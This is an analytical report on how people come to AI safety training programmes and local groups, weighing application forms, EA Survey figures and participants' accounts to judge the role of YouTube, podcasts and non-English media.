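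Only about 18 of 63 active participants gave feedback in the winter and about 8 of 60 in the summer, so the two percentages represent roughly nine people and two people. The true winter share could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the participants who didn't respond would have agreed with the nine, to 86%, if all of them would have. The same calculation for the summer gives a range of 3% to 90%. The real shares were probably nowhere near these extremes, but the survey can't show where in between they lay. People who enjoyed the course were presumably more likely to fill in the form and to credit the course with their interest.

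The spring 2025 round attracted 372 applicants, more than four times as many as in summer 2024. AIS Collab Germany says it did "minimal outreach, primarily through established local groups". This is some evidence that local groups can fill an introductory course, but it relies on the organisers' account, and applicants might have said they found the course in other ways.

By then the course was international, with 15 participants in Paris and 10 in Moscow, two cities with active AI safety groups that use the local language. The report only records where participants lived, so it doesn't show whether they found the course through CeSIA's events or the Russian Telegram groups. The organisers recommended reaching beyond effective altruism networks, which suggests they thought many participants came from those networks.

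### The published figures together

"None known" in the table means no figure was found, though the programme may have one. "Not published" means the programme's report on that round or survey leaves the figure out.

| Programme and year | Who answered | What they were asked about sources | Video, podcast or language recorded? | Shares by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good application forms, 2026 | Applicants | "How did you find out about ML4Good?", with 8 and later 12 options, plus "Other" | Unclear | None known |
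| ML4Good impact assessment, 2026 | Alumni (340 covered) | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| BlueDot Impact, June 2024 | Applicants | Where they heard about the course, combined with tracking links | No video site among the five advertising platforms | Compared for advertising platforms only |
| MATS, summer 2023 | Applicants | Wording not given | MATS looked for applicants from Miles's YouTube and TikTok | No "massive influx"; no number |
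| MATS alumni, 2024 | 72 people (46%) | None known | None known | None known |
| MATS alumni, 2025 | 123 people (response rate not published) | How MATS had helped them, not how they found it | Not published | Not published |
| ARENA 6.0, 2025 | 27 of 27 participants | No source question reported | Not published | Not published |
| AI Safety Camp, outside assessment | Past participants | None known | None known | None known |
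| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | About 18 of 63 (29%) | Whether they would have engaged without the course | Not published | Not published |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | About 8 of 60 (13%) | Whether they would have taken part without the course | Not published | Not published |

No split of applicants' sources by country is known for any of these programmes.

### Why an old video disappears from the answers

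In *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report*, a software engineer who attended the British camp in September 2024 describes having had "a hobby interest in AI safety for about 2 years", and taking a BlueDot course during that time. The interest began in about 2022, the year of ML4Good's first bootcamp in France. If a video prompted it, that video is very unlikely to have mentioned a British camp held two years later, so it would have been the wrong answer on a form asking how the engineer found out about ML4Good.

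Letting applicants tick several boxes wouldn't solve this. A conscientious applicant who reads "How did you find out about ML4Good?" will list everywhere they heard of ML4Good but leave out the video that made them care about AI risk.

Deadlines push the answers further towards recent prompts. ARENA accepted initial applications for its sixth course for only 15 days, from 6 to 21 June 2025. To apply, people had to hear about the opening during that fortnight or already be watching for it. Job boards and mailing lists can tell thousands of people at the right moment, so applicants are more likely to name them than a two-year-old video, however much the video influenced them.

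The resulting error could be large. Suppose 100 people apply to a bootcamp, and 40 of them first took AI risk seriously because of a video in their own language. Two of those 40 applied through a link under a video, and the other 38 found the bootcamp on a job board or through a friend. If the application form asked only how people found the bootcamp, video would account for 2% of the answers, and the organisers might reasonably decide to stop working with YouTubers. These numbers are invented, but nothing the programmes have published rules out a gap that large.

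Answers to the same question can also overstate a video's influence. Someone who has read LessWrong for years and already plans to apply might see the deadline in a French video and click the link underneath. They would then appear as a recruit from French YouTube, although the video only helped them find the application page.

### Three questions that would find it

A programme could separate first sources from last prompts with three questions:

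1. "Where did you first come across the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous? Please name the video, podcast, book, website or person if you can, and give the language and the approximate year."
2. "Since then, what has done most to make you consider working on AI safety? Name up to three things, such as a channel, a forum, a chat group, a course or a person, with the language of each."
3. "What led you to apply to this programme now?"

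The imaginary Camille would then give all three of her answers on one form, and an organiser could see that French-language media had mattered early on and that an English website had led her to apply.

The first two questions should come before any list of options. A list reminds people of well-known sources and leaves out small ones, and few organisers in London would think to include The Flares or Start in AI Safety. Free text takes longer to analyse, but ARENA has already sorted participants' written answers about what they had gained into themes, counting 46 mentions from 26 people. ML4Good's 2025 form allowed 750 characters per answer, which is more than enough to name a channel, a language and a year.

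Applicants may also tailor their answers to improve their chances of being accepted. Someone who thinks LessWrong sounds more serious than a YouTube video has a reason to mention LessWrong. Programmes could promise on the form that the people choosing participants won't see these answers. Asking only after the decisions would remove the incentive, but programmes would then hear mostly from people they had accepted and couldn't compare them with other applicants.

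None of this would make people's memories more reliable, but a programme could check how far applicants overstate what they have seen. After the open questions, it could show them a list of channels in their language, including one that doesn't exist. If 5% say they have watched the invented channel, then 6% for a real but obscure one is little evidence that applicants have watched it.

One bootcamp would have too few applicants to reveal much about any single country. If 3 of 30 French applicants named a French channel, the share would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 27%. With 30 of 300, it would run from about 7% to 14%. ML4Good would have to combine several rounds to reach 300 applicants from France. It could get there sooner by pooling answers with BlueDot, MATS and ARENA, if they put the same three questions on their forms and anyone who had applied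 to more than one programme was counted only once.

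## What do wider community surveys say about YouTube and podcasts, country by country?

Training programmes have published almost nothing about where their applicants first came across AI risk. The closest figures come from surveys of the communities that many of those applicants belong to. The largest is the EA Survey, which has asked people in effective altruism since 2014 where they first heard of the movement. Rethink Priorities' report on one round, *EA Survey 2020*, contains the only known count of people who first heard of it through French YouTube channels.

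### Why use a survey about effective altruism?

Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism. Earlier analyses of the EA Survey suggested that about 60% of its longtermists, people who prioritize protecting the long-term future, had previously put another cause first. Someone might join because of malaria nets and decide years later that AI matters more. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that the roughly 1,850 people who answered the 2024 survey's questions about causes rated AI risk and global health near the top.

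But someone who watched Ego's video, went straight to an ML4Good bootcamp and never took an interest in effective altruism would probably not appear in the survey. Many respondents are donors or work on causes other than AI safety. A respondent may also have first heard of effective altruism from a source that had nothing to do with AI.

In the 2018 survey, 12% of all respondents first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with 26% of those who supported work on AI and the long-term future. The overall figure was therefore less than half of LessWrong's share among the people most likely to become AI safety researchers. Overall figures for French or German channels could be off by as much, in either direction.

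Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, ran a smaller survey of people closer to AI safety work. It asked a few hundred people in 2020, and again in 2023, what had influenced their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. About 2% of the 2020 respondents had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas through a podcast, compared with about 7% in that year's EA Survey.

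The gap probably reflects when people joined. Half of the grantmaker's respondents had come across these ideas by about 2015, before podcasts brought many people in. The grantmaker had looked for people who came to its advisers' attention from 2017 onwards, so respondents typically took two to four years to get noticed after first meeting the ideas. If French viewers take as long, a video from late 2024 would produce few visible researchers before late 2026.

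### What people answered in 2024

The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents and is the latest with known results on where people first heard of effective altruism. Respondents chose one source for that question. They could then choose several things that had been important for getting them involved, and those who chose any picked 3.7 on average.

| Source | First heard, 2019 | First heard, 2024 | Important for getting involved, 2024 |
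|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 14% | 17.9% | 45% |
| 80,000 Hours | 9.6% | 15.8% | 59.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 6.8% | 8.4% | 25.4% |
| Podcast | 5.6% | about 7% | about 20% |
| LessWrong | 9.6% | 6–7% | about 20% |
| Video other than a TED talk | no separate figure | about 2% | not published |

The approximate figures combine the published results for different groups of respondents. For example, video was the first source for 2% of men, 0.4% of women and 5.6% of people who were non-binary or described their gender in another way. Weighting these percentages by group size gives 1.8% overall, or roughly 35 people.

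Video therefore introduced few respondents to the movement, though probably somewhat more than the responses show. The answer options overlap, as ML4Good's can, so someone who discovered 80,000 Hours through its YouTube channel could reasonably have chosen "80,000 Hours". No option covers national chat groups, so a member of a French Discord server might have chosen an EA group, the online community or a friend.

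The largest changes over ten years were at LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. LessWrong fell from 39.1% of first sources in 2014 to 6–7% now. 80,000 Hours rose from 3–5% in 2014 and 2015 to 15.8%, and to 24.6% among the newest members. It has since decided to focus on advanced AI, so someone who finds it now is more likely to hear about AI safety early. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes public communication projects as "often someone's first introduction to the topic", but the examples it gives are in English.

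LessWrong's importance for getting people involved has fallen much less than its role in introducing them to the movement. In every survey since 2017, about a fifth of respondents have called it important for getting involved. Podcasts show the same pattern in 2024, when 7% of respondents had heard of the movement through one and about 20% said podcasts were important for getting involved.

A single podcast host can also introduce many people to effective altruism. Of the people who got involved in 2020, 15.2% had first heard of it on a podcast. That year Sam Harris, an American writer with a very large audience, had interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill and publicly pledged to give to charity. Rethink Priorities attributed 59% of the podcast answers to Harris. Podcasts became less important among people who joined after 2022.

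So a popular host in another language could probably bring people into the movement too, though nobody has shown that one has done so on this scale. Half of the 136 people who named podcasts in 2024 mentioned Harris's, and the next three most-mentioned shows were also American. Another 13% didn't specify a show, which leaves about 20 people for all other podcasts in any language combined.

### How the survey found its respondents

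How respondents reach a survey can change its results a great deal. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many LessWrong readers follow, made up 4.4% of first sources in 2022 and 8.4% in 2024. But 14.6% of the 2024 respondents had reached the survey through the blog, which was not among the main referrers in 2022. Without those respondents, its 2024 share was 4.6%.

Excluding everyone who reached the survey through the blog would undercount the people who first heard of effective altruism there, because they are also more likely to see the survey there. Still, most of the apparent growth could have come from blog readers clicking a link to the survey rather than from the blog introducing more people to the movement.

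The same test lowers 80,000 Hours' share from 15.8% to 11.5%, still far above its share in 2014. LessWrong's share may instead be too low. In 2022, only 27 of more than 3,500 respondents arrived through a link on LessWrong, so its readers who don't follow effective altruism had little chance of taking part.

The 2022 survey was also likely to miss people who came through non-English media. Most respondents found the survey through the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours, emails, or links that other respondents shared, and 7.5% found it through local groups. A French viewer who had never joined a group or visited an English-language site would have been unlikely to hear about it. If Monsieur Phi had put a link under a video, the French share of responses could have jumped without anyone new joining the movement.

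### Nine people and two French channels

In the 2020 survey, 1,912 people (88% of respondents) said where they had first heard of effective altruism. Of these, 167 chose "Other" and wrote their own answer, and 17 of them mentioned YouTube. Nine of the 17 named Monsieur Phi or Science4All, French channels about philosophy and mathematics, and two named a Polish channel, Everyday Hero.

Nine out of 17 is 53%, but with so few people the true share could easily be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range as

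(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. With p = 9/17 and n = 17, this comes to 0.524 ± 0.214, or about 31% to 74%. The French channels could thus account for a third of such answers or for three-quarters.

The nine people are 0.5% of everyone who answered the question, with a range of about 0.25% to 0.9%. All 17 YouTube answers make up 0.9%. In 2019, 10 of the 2,137 people who answered wrote in YouTube, and the increase since then is small enough that it could be chance.

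These ranges allow only for chance in who answered, not for the design of the question, which probably made the French channels look more dominant among videos than they were. Many popular English sources had their own options. Someone who watched Peter Singer's TED talk on YouTube could choose "TED Talk", and someone who watched Harris interview MacAskill there could choose "Podcast". Viewers of Monsieur Phi had no such option, so they were more likely to end up among the 17. The answers therefore don't show that half of all the people who discovered effective altruism through a video watched it in French.

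Still, nine people could be a large share of the movement in France. If 3% of respondents, about 57 people, lived there and all nine were among them, the two channels would have introduced 16% of respondents in France to effective altruism. That is more than the 12.8% who named 80,000 Hours across the whole survey. If 6% lived in France, the figure would be 8%. The real share is unknown because the published results don't give first sources by country, and some of the nine may have lived in Belgium, Switzerland or Canada.

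The answers show that at least a few people found an international, mostly English-speaking movement through a French-language channel and stayed close enough to it to take its survey. French channels also clearly stood out among the videos that people wrote in. But the answers are about effective altruism, and nothing published shows whether any of the nine later took an AI safety course or worked in the field. The videos they remembered may not have mentioned AI.

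No later survey has answered this question. For the 2024 survey, the researchers listed the podcasts, books and authors that respondents named most often, but did not list any video channels. Much of the recent French material on AI risk, such as The Flares' 2026 videos, also came out after that survey.

### What is known by country

The survey's published results do show where respondents live. In 2024, 34.4% lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 7.0% in Germany and 5.8% in the Netherlands. Only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, and half of those, about 70 people, lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. That is too few to say much about Portuguese, Hindi or Chinese media.

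Germany had around 145 respondents. If seven of them had first heard of effective altruism in a video, the share would be 5%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. That would be precise enough to tell whether video was a major source in Germany, but not to compare two German channels.

The researchers have written private reports for several national and city groups, and offer more on request. When an organiser in Estonia asked about the country's results, they compared its 37 respondents with everyone else and found no very clear differences in first sources. A group in France could ask them for the same comparison, and for the number of French respondents who named Monsieur Phi or Science4All in 2020. The work would probably take them a few hours, and would replace the guess of 3% with a real figure.

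Local group membership is one of the few relevant survey results already available by country. In 2024, about 22% of American respondents and 26% of British ones belonged to a local group, compared with 40–80% in many other countries. This may be because groups matter more where there is less material in the local language. It may also be because group leaders in a small country can persuade nearly all their members to take the survey, which would raise the percentage even if many people had entered the movement alone through videos.

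The survey also breaks down by ethnicity how respondents first heard of the movement. Podcasts were the source for 8.6% of white respondents and 2.9% of others, while 80,000 Hours was the source for 13.4% of white respondents and 22.4% of others. Ethnicity is a poor guide to language, since many non-white respondents live in English-speaking countries and most respondents in France and Germany are white.

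### Half the answers from one YouTuber's audience

The much larger role that YouTube appears to play in a survey on AI safety itself may partly reflect who answered it. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people trying to enter the field, ran the survey in early 2021. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the survey's organiser estimated that half of the respondents had come from the audience of Rob Miles's English-language channel.

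The organiser based this estimate on when the replies arrived. Presumably they surged after Miles told viewers about the survey. Timing is reasonable evidence if the surge was large and nobody else publicised the survey that day, but it can't distinguish Miles's regular viewers from people who got the link from a friend.

Even if the estimate is right, it measures how people found the survey. AI Safety Support had spread the survey as widely as it could, and most respondents had never dealt with the organisation before. If Miles hadn't mentioned it, viewers of his channel might have made up a tenth of respondents. If a popular French YouTuber had mentioned it as well as Miles, a third of respondents might have come from France. Neither change would have affected how anyone first became interested in AI risk. Some of Miles's viewers had probably read about the subject for years before they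 found his channel.

The result does show that a YouTuber can get people who are interested in AI safety to do something small, like filling in a form. Applying for a fellowship is much harder, which may be why MATS saw no "massive influx" after Miles mentioned it in 2023.

The survey was mainly about what was holding people back. *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* lists requests for reading lists, online courses, job listings and other people to work with. One respondent wanted to know "how to get into AI safety". The organiser later recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed. If many of Miles's viewers were among them, a link to a course or a directory of groups might have helped them more than another video about the dangers.

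### LessWrong and national surveys

An analysis of the user-run *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* was planned for late January 2026, but there are no known results on how respondents first found the community. An earlier LessWrong census had about 550 respondents, half of them in the United States, with 37 in Germany, 20 in Russia and 17 in France.

Everyone who answers a LessWrong census has already found the site, so the census can't show how many people enter AI safety without it. It could show how many of the site's readers started with media in their own language, but 17 French readers are too few for a reliable answer. If five of them named a French channel, the share would be 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 53%.

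Others have tried to ask people in AI safety directly. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* invited readers to take a long survey that included their first exposure to the subject. One commenter asked why it was worth the time, and suggested that a plan to collect and publish hundreds of answers would be a good reason. No results are known. The organisers of the Alignment Jam hackathons also had 70 detailed answers to a survey about which arguments had persuaded people to take AI risk seriously, or "what converted you", and offered to share them privately. Those answers might show whether people remembered a video, a friend or a LessWrong post, but 70 people spread over many countries are too few to show much about any one language.

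*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel* covers 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. It is mainly about their career difficulties, and a shortage of well-paid local jobs was among the biggest. It doesn't cover where people first heard about AI safety, and because both countries are English-speaking, such data would be of little use for judging the effect of non-English media.

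But it does show that one organiser can reach both people who work in the field and people who want to join it, the two groups whose first sources would be most useful to compare. An organiser in France, Germany, Spain, Latin America or Japan could do the same and ask about first sources and their language. With labelled links like BlueDot's, the organiser could check whether a source looked important only because its own audience had answered, as the EA Survey's researchers did for Astral Codex Ten.

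## What do organisers and new entrants report from experience?

Organisers and entrants describe parts of the path into AI safety research that surveys miss, such as what students did after a talk or why someone put off applying for months. Most organisers were seeking funding when they wrote. Most entrants wrote to tell future applicants what a bootcamp was like, so few explained where they first heard about AI risk.

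### Informed students and missing applicants

Clément Dumas, who has been a MATS fellow, was studying for a master's degree in computer science at ENS Paris-Saclay, a leading French university, and wanted a career in AI safety research. In a comment supporting CeSIA's request for money to advise YouTubers, Dumas wrote that Ego's video had made AI safety "much more mainstream in France". Relatives had asked questions about it, and when Dumas gave a talk on AI safety at the university, many students had watched the video and already knew the basics of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

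The video had therefore reached some of the students whom training programmes want. It is less certain that it taught them about alignment, because students who attend a talk on AI safety probably know more about it than their classmates do. If the talk was at ENS Paris-Saclay, some of them may have learned the basics in an accredited course that EffiSciences had taught there by 2023, as Dana, Ségerie and Berthet report in *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*. Dumas gave no numbers and didn't mention anyone applying to a programme.

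Carolina Oliveira was one of ML4Good's two full-time employees in a year when it was running 12 bootcamps. Oliveira told Gaspar in their interview that ML4Good hadn't worked out what to tell people outside its existing circle, or where to find them: "If we knew where to look, we'd already be there!" Gaspar had a professional interest in the problem as the founder of AI Safety Hungary, whose staff had launched an agency that runs social media adverts for similar groups, according to EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together*. But Oliveira's admission did ML4Good no credit, which makes it more believable than most of what organisers write about their own work.

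Dumas and Oliveira can both be right. ML4Good had six or seven applicants for every place but was short of motivated people from new backgrounds. Dumas's students might have been such people, but a student can know what alignment means without having heard of ML4Good or wanting to spend eight days at a bootcamp taught in English. The organisation also runs bootcamps on several continents, and a French video does little to fill one in Colombia. ML4Good could check whether Ego's video helped by comparing the number of applications from France before and after the video came out.

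Organisers of introductory talks found that knowledge alone seldom led to further involvement. EffiSciences reached about 250 students through talks on AI risk, and about 10 were still in touch when Dana and colleagues wrote their report. They blamed the lack of quick feedback between speaker and audience, and concluded that engaging people seemed to require one-to-one contact. AI Safety Hungary's two lectures at student residences were poorly attended and led to few course sign-ups, and the group later put less effort into talks. Videos also lack quick feedback, since viewers can't ask whether they would be good at AI safety research. A video can still recruit more people than a talk if its audience is thousands of times larger.

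### What entrants remember

Jérémy Perret gives the clearest account of what first led someone to the subject, which in his case was English-language fiction. He was living in France when he found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which he had found through TV Tropes, an English-language website about storytelling conventions. He was 22 and had started a doctorate in computer science when he introduced himself on the forum. He went on to organise meetups and now wants to make material on alignment in French.

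Osmani Redondo runs an AI safety group in Madrid. Before she took a BlueDot course, she knew that AI safety was a concern but had no idea what to do about it. The course gave her a direction, and she followed it with BlueDot's bootcamp on operations, the work of keeping organisations running. At the time, she was a cloud architect hoping to move into operations, not research.

Redondo also noticed that little was available in Spanish for people who wanted to go beyond the basics. When she explained AI safety to colleagues in Madrid or contacts in Colombia, she reworked the ideas as well as translating the words. In *Starting a Spanish-language AI safety newsletter*, she adds that many of the field's basic texts have no official translation. If she is right, few people can have entered the field through serious Spanish-language material, because hardly any existed. She has an interest in making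 the gap look large, since she started the newsletter to fill it.

Eitan Sprejer, a physics student in Buenos Aires, told an audience that he had always been interested in machine learning. He then attended ML4Good, a bootcamp in Brazil, and became so absorbed in AI safety that he started a group at home and taught a 12-week course. He didn't mention how he had found the bootcamp. He is now a full-time AI safety researcher and has twice been a teaching assistant at ML4Good, according to *Our Team* from the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which he co-founded.

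The project manager who attended the Lyon bootcamp in 2026 is a clear contrary case, living in Germany but naming no German-language source.

Other bootcamp reports are vaguer about how people became interested in AI safety. *Reflections on ML4Good* mentions a "latent interest" before the 2024 German camp but doesn't trace it to anything. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, by another participant, gives no first source either, but says the participant came home with a long list of AI safety podcasts and blog posts. If this person later reported listening to podcasts in a survey, researchers could easily take that as a reason for attending the bootcamp rather than a result of it.

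A participant in ML4Good's Singapore bootcamp in September 2025 had been unsure whether to enter AI safety. The other people there provided much of the encouragement, and the participant might have been less inclined to continue if those people had been unwelcoming. The participant didn't credit a video, forum or podcast.

The British camp of March 2024 brought together people from across Europe. According to *Experience report ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, they ranged from full-time workers in effective altruism to people who had never heard of the alignment problem. A video on AI risk therefore cannot have brought that last group to the camp. Such participants are probably rarer now that ML4Good asks applicants to have taken a first step into the field. Its examples of a first step do not include watching videos.

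One reader who had been unsure whether to apply to ML4Good decided to do so after finding a LessWrong post, *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, by a participant from London. The reader attended the French camp in 2025. They must have known about ML4Good already, so the post led them to apply but was not how they first heard of the programme.

| Entrant | First source | Last prompt | Language of sources named |
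|---|---|---|---|
| Perret, France | Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, found through TV Tropes | Not given | English |
| Redondo, Madrid | Not given | Not given | English (BlueDot's courses) |
| Sprejer, Buenos Aires | Not given | Not given | None named |
| Lyon participant, 2026 | Books, articles and podcasts | 80,000 Hours job board | English |
| Singapore participant, 2025 | Not given | Not given | None named |
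| German camp, 2024: *Reflections on ML4Good* | Not given | Not given | None named |
| German camp, 2024: *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* | Not given | Not given | None named |
| British camp, March 2024 | Not given | Wanted contacts in Europe and practice in coding | English (BlueDot's reading lists) |
| Reader who attended the French camp, 2025 | Not given | A post on LessWrong | English |

None of the nine people credits a video, podcast or chat group in a national language. However, only two name a first source, and the Lyon participant names a mixture. The other seven could all have started with a video in French, German or Spanish, and the table would not show it. The accounts are also all in English, and several appeared on LessWrong. Someone who came through a French Discord server and never took to LessWrong would have had less reason to write there.

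Videos can start a career change. One aspiring researcher describes coming across a video by Rob Miles, then finding 80,000 Hours and effective altruism, and deciding to switch careers. They planned to be working as a researcher in about two years. Miles's channel is in English, so this account doesn't show that non-English media have the same effect.

### What people do in the groups

Rob Miles and Rational Animations, both English-language channels, have Discord servers for their viewers, so a viewer can go from watching to asking questions within minutes. AISafety.com's *Communities* directory rates Miles's server as very active. The directory's listing for the French server, Sécurité de l'IA, doesn't connect it to any channel, so a French viewer has to look for it.

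A group that leaves its members to organise themselves may soon stop meeting. In November 2022, EffiSciences set up four study groups of five students each, most of whom had already attended a bootcamp. The remote groups struggled to agree on meeting times and soon gave up. Members could ask the organisers for help but didn't. Weekly meetings at a Paris university worked better. Each included a talk, a discussion and time to work together, and attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15. A chat server with no regular events could fail in the same way as the remote groups, although asking an occasional question takes much less commitment than completing a project.

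AI Safety Tokyo met more regularly. Its founder, Blaine Rogers, held 47 weekly study groups in the first year, with an average of seven people at each. Of the 52 people who came, 31 returned at least once. Members discussed recent research or policy at roughly the level of a university seminar, but didn't need specialist knowledge. Rogers thought it mattered that he spoke Japanese and lived in Japan, where he could knock on people's doors and invite them to lunch.

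Rogers also mentions a separate online study group in Japanese, run by Masayuki Nagai of EA Japan, and a Twitter personality who had given talks on alignment in Japanese. Takahashi (2024) reports that the AI Alignment Network, the other Japanese organisation in the directory, had about 100 active members on Slack in June 2024. Japanese speakers therefore had people to talk to in their own language, but none of these organisers says how many joined after watching or reading something in Japanese.

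Redondo is an organiser of IA Safety (IAS), a Spanish-speaking community. It held monthly online meetups, sponsored by BlueDot, for several months before its first in-person event, which was held in Spanish in Madrid in April 2026. Redondo also helped to lead a Spanish-language study course in February and March 2026, which ENAIS, the European Network for AI Safety, opened to Spanish speakers at any level. A beginner can now spend several months on AI safety in Spanish before needing English. Beginners in Buenos Aires need it sooner, because BAISH asks participants in its introductory course for a good level of English.

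Many people drop out even when a course has a fixed schedule. In the winter 2023 round of AIS Collab Germany, attendance fell from about 90% to about 40% by the eighth week, and 30 of the 63 active participants finished. The few who gave feedback rated the sense of community at about 8.9 out of 10, but they had probably stayed in the course.

AI Safety Hungary received 378 applications for four introductory rounds between autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, and 69 people (18%) completed the course. It had been promoting its courses with social media adverts, and some people who apply after seeing an advert never start. Organisers who hope to fill a course through a video can expect similar losses.

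People can also first hear of AI safety from the group itself. At a hackathon in Chile, 76% of the 26 survey respondents had never heard of AI safety before the event, according to *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective*. AI Safety México reports that most participants at its event came from two partner universities and that only a handful had encountered the subject before. A group can therefore reach beginners through a university partnership, without needing a YouTube channel.

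### How members hear about openings

AI Safety Colombia posts entry-level opportunities in its WhatsApp group every day. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes how the organiser also met participants individually after a weekend hackathon in Bogotá and encouraged them to take BlueDot courses. The hackathon drew 179 applicants, and 33 people attended on the first day. The organiser, a volunteer with a full-time job, was running out of time to follow up with those who wanted to continue.

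AI Safety Hungary sends a newsletter listing events, jobs, volunteering and new reading. In December 2024 it went to 530 people, of whom 357 opened it and 33 clicked a link. The organisers think the list grew faster than its readership because many people joined through adverts and then never took the course. Some of the 33 may have clicked only on an article, so fewer may have looked at a job or programme.

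BAISH is testing a tool that reads a member's CV and alerts them to suitable jobs, grants and programmes. This could save organisers time, but forgetting a deadline isn't the only reason people fail to apply.

Perret, who had known about the field for years, described putting off an application to Successif, an organisation that could help him find a more useful career. He visited its stand at a conference in London in 2025 to push himself to apply, but still hadn't done so when he wrote about it. A friend then set a reminder to check that he did. He could also have messaged people at CeSIA for some time, but made contact only when they were at the same conference. Another French video would have told him nothing new, but meeting people helped, as did having a friend who would ask whether he had applied.

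### Who counts the people who go on

Few groups publish a number for how many members later join a programme or find work in AI safety.

| Group | What members do | How openings reach them | Published count of people who went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAS | Monthly meetups in Spanish | Not known | None known |
| AI Safety Tokyo | Seminars on research and policy | Introductions to other organisations | At least 4 people in the first year |
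| AIS Collab Germany | Weekly course discussions | Not known | None; participants report career plans |
| BAISH | Courses, paper discussions and research | Alerts from a tool now in testing | 20 in outside programmes, 5 in full-time roles |
| AI Safety Hungary | Online courses, coworking and occasional meetups | Monthly newsletter | "A small number", with no figure |
| AI Safety Colombia | Hackathon, WhatsApp group and individual meetings | Daily WhatsApp posts | None known |

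The most detailed count is in BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow*, a request for money to pay staff. BAISH says it helped 20 members get into outside fellowships and training programmes, including eight at ML4Good and two at ARENA. It also says it was "instrumental" in placing five members in full-time roles, a count that includes its own directors. These numbers show that people move from a local group to the international programmes, but not where they first heard of AI risk or how many would have applied without BAISH.

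BAISH could learn more than most groups about how people find the field, because about half of the 50 to 80 people at its monthly social events are newcomers. An organiser could ask each newcomer at the door what brought them and in which language they first came across AI risk.

Dividing 20 by the size of a chat group would give an unreliable conversion rate. BAISH reports more than 250 people in its WhatsApp community, but its website lists more than 120 in one place and more than 200 in another. Some people belong to more than one chat, others have stopped reading, and those who left after finding a job may no longer be counted.

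The Buenos Aires figures also overlap with ML4Good's. ML4Good counts BAISH, the Buenos Aires group, among the communities its alumni founded, and BAISH counts the members it has since sent to ML4Good. Both claims are fair, but adding the two organisations' results together would count some people twice.

The four people AI Safety Tokyo counted were mid-career professionals and academics. One was working closely with the AI Alignment Network, another was starting an organisation to share safety practices among AI companies, a third was looking into safety research, and the fourth was looking for a job. Rogers published this count while asking to be paid for the group's first year. When a potential funder asked how much of the value was due to his own work, he attributed nearly all the results he had listed to it. A member agreed, and disclosed being a friend of Rogers.

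In a later update, AI Safety Tokyo reported that many of its regular members wanted careers in AI safety but couldn't find good opportunities in Japan. EffiSciences had a similar problem in France by 2023, when many students couldn't get a first internship. Redondo hears from directors of other regional groups that good people move into fields with clearer career paths. A channel could persuade hundreds of Japanese engineers to care about AI risk and still add few researchers if they couldn't find jobs in the field.

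In a report, EffiSciences compared several ways of recruiting. It considered 16 of the 36 participants (44%) in its first two bootcamps highly involved afterwards, compared with 3 of about 150 (2%) at its own hackathons. But the bootcamps took people who were already motivated, and the organisers saw their one-day introductory courses as a good filter for bootcamp applicants, so the 44% is partly due to other events. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who co-wrote the report, also co-founded ML4Good, which the report rates as EffiSciences' best programme.

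### People who never write a report

Almost everyone quoted here stayed in touch with AI safety. People who watched Ego's video, worried briefly and moved on had no reason to post about it on LessWrong. Some 240 of the roughly 250 students at EffiSciences' talks had lost contact, and their reasons would be more useful to an organiser than another favourable bootcamp review. They may have disagreed with the arguments, found the English too hard or never heard about the next event.

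Asking for stories on a forum produces the same bias. In *How did you find out about AI Safety?*, a researcher studying how awareness of the subject spreads asked LessWrong readers how they had learned of it. Like a LessWrong census, the question could not reach viewers who never found the site. French replies could still be useful if they named a channel and a year, because one reliable account is enough to show that a route exists.

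Second-hand accounts need even more care. One person used a course's Slack group to ask people with a machine-learning background what had convinced them to work on AI safety, and reported that three who replied had all been deeply influenced by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One of the people contacted then commented that they hadn't mentioned the book at all.

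## Do entrants rely on local media or on LessWrong and other English forums?

Entrants can first hear about AI risk in their own language, but almost all of them have to work in English by the time they join a major training programme. No known survey of entrants includes a question comparing local media with the English forums. The best evidence is what programmes require at each stage, a few figures, and the experience of people who have translated material or run groups.

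### Where English takes over

Local media are most likely to matter when people first hear about AI risk. French viewers can watch Ego's video without knowing English. Even people who read English at work may prefer their own language when they are relaxing, which is probably when they are most open to a new subject. LessWrong's share of first sources in the EA Survey has also fallen, which suggests that the forums matter less as a starting point than they once did.

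Reading further is harder without English. *Translations Into Other Languages* (jaimeastorga2000, Althaus and colleagues) lists volunteer translations of writing from LessWrong. The February 2023 version includes French translations of two of Yudkowsky's hundreds of essays.

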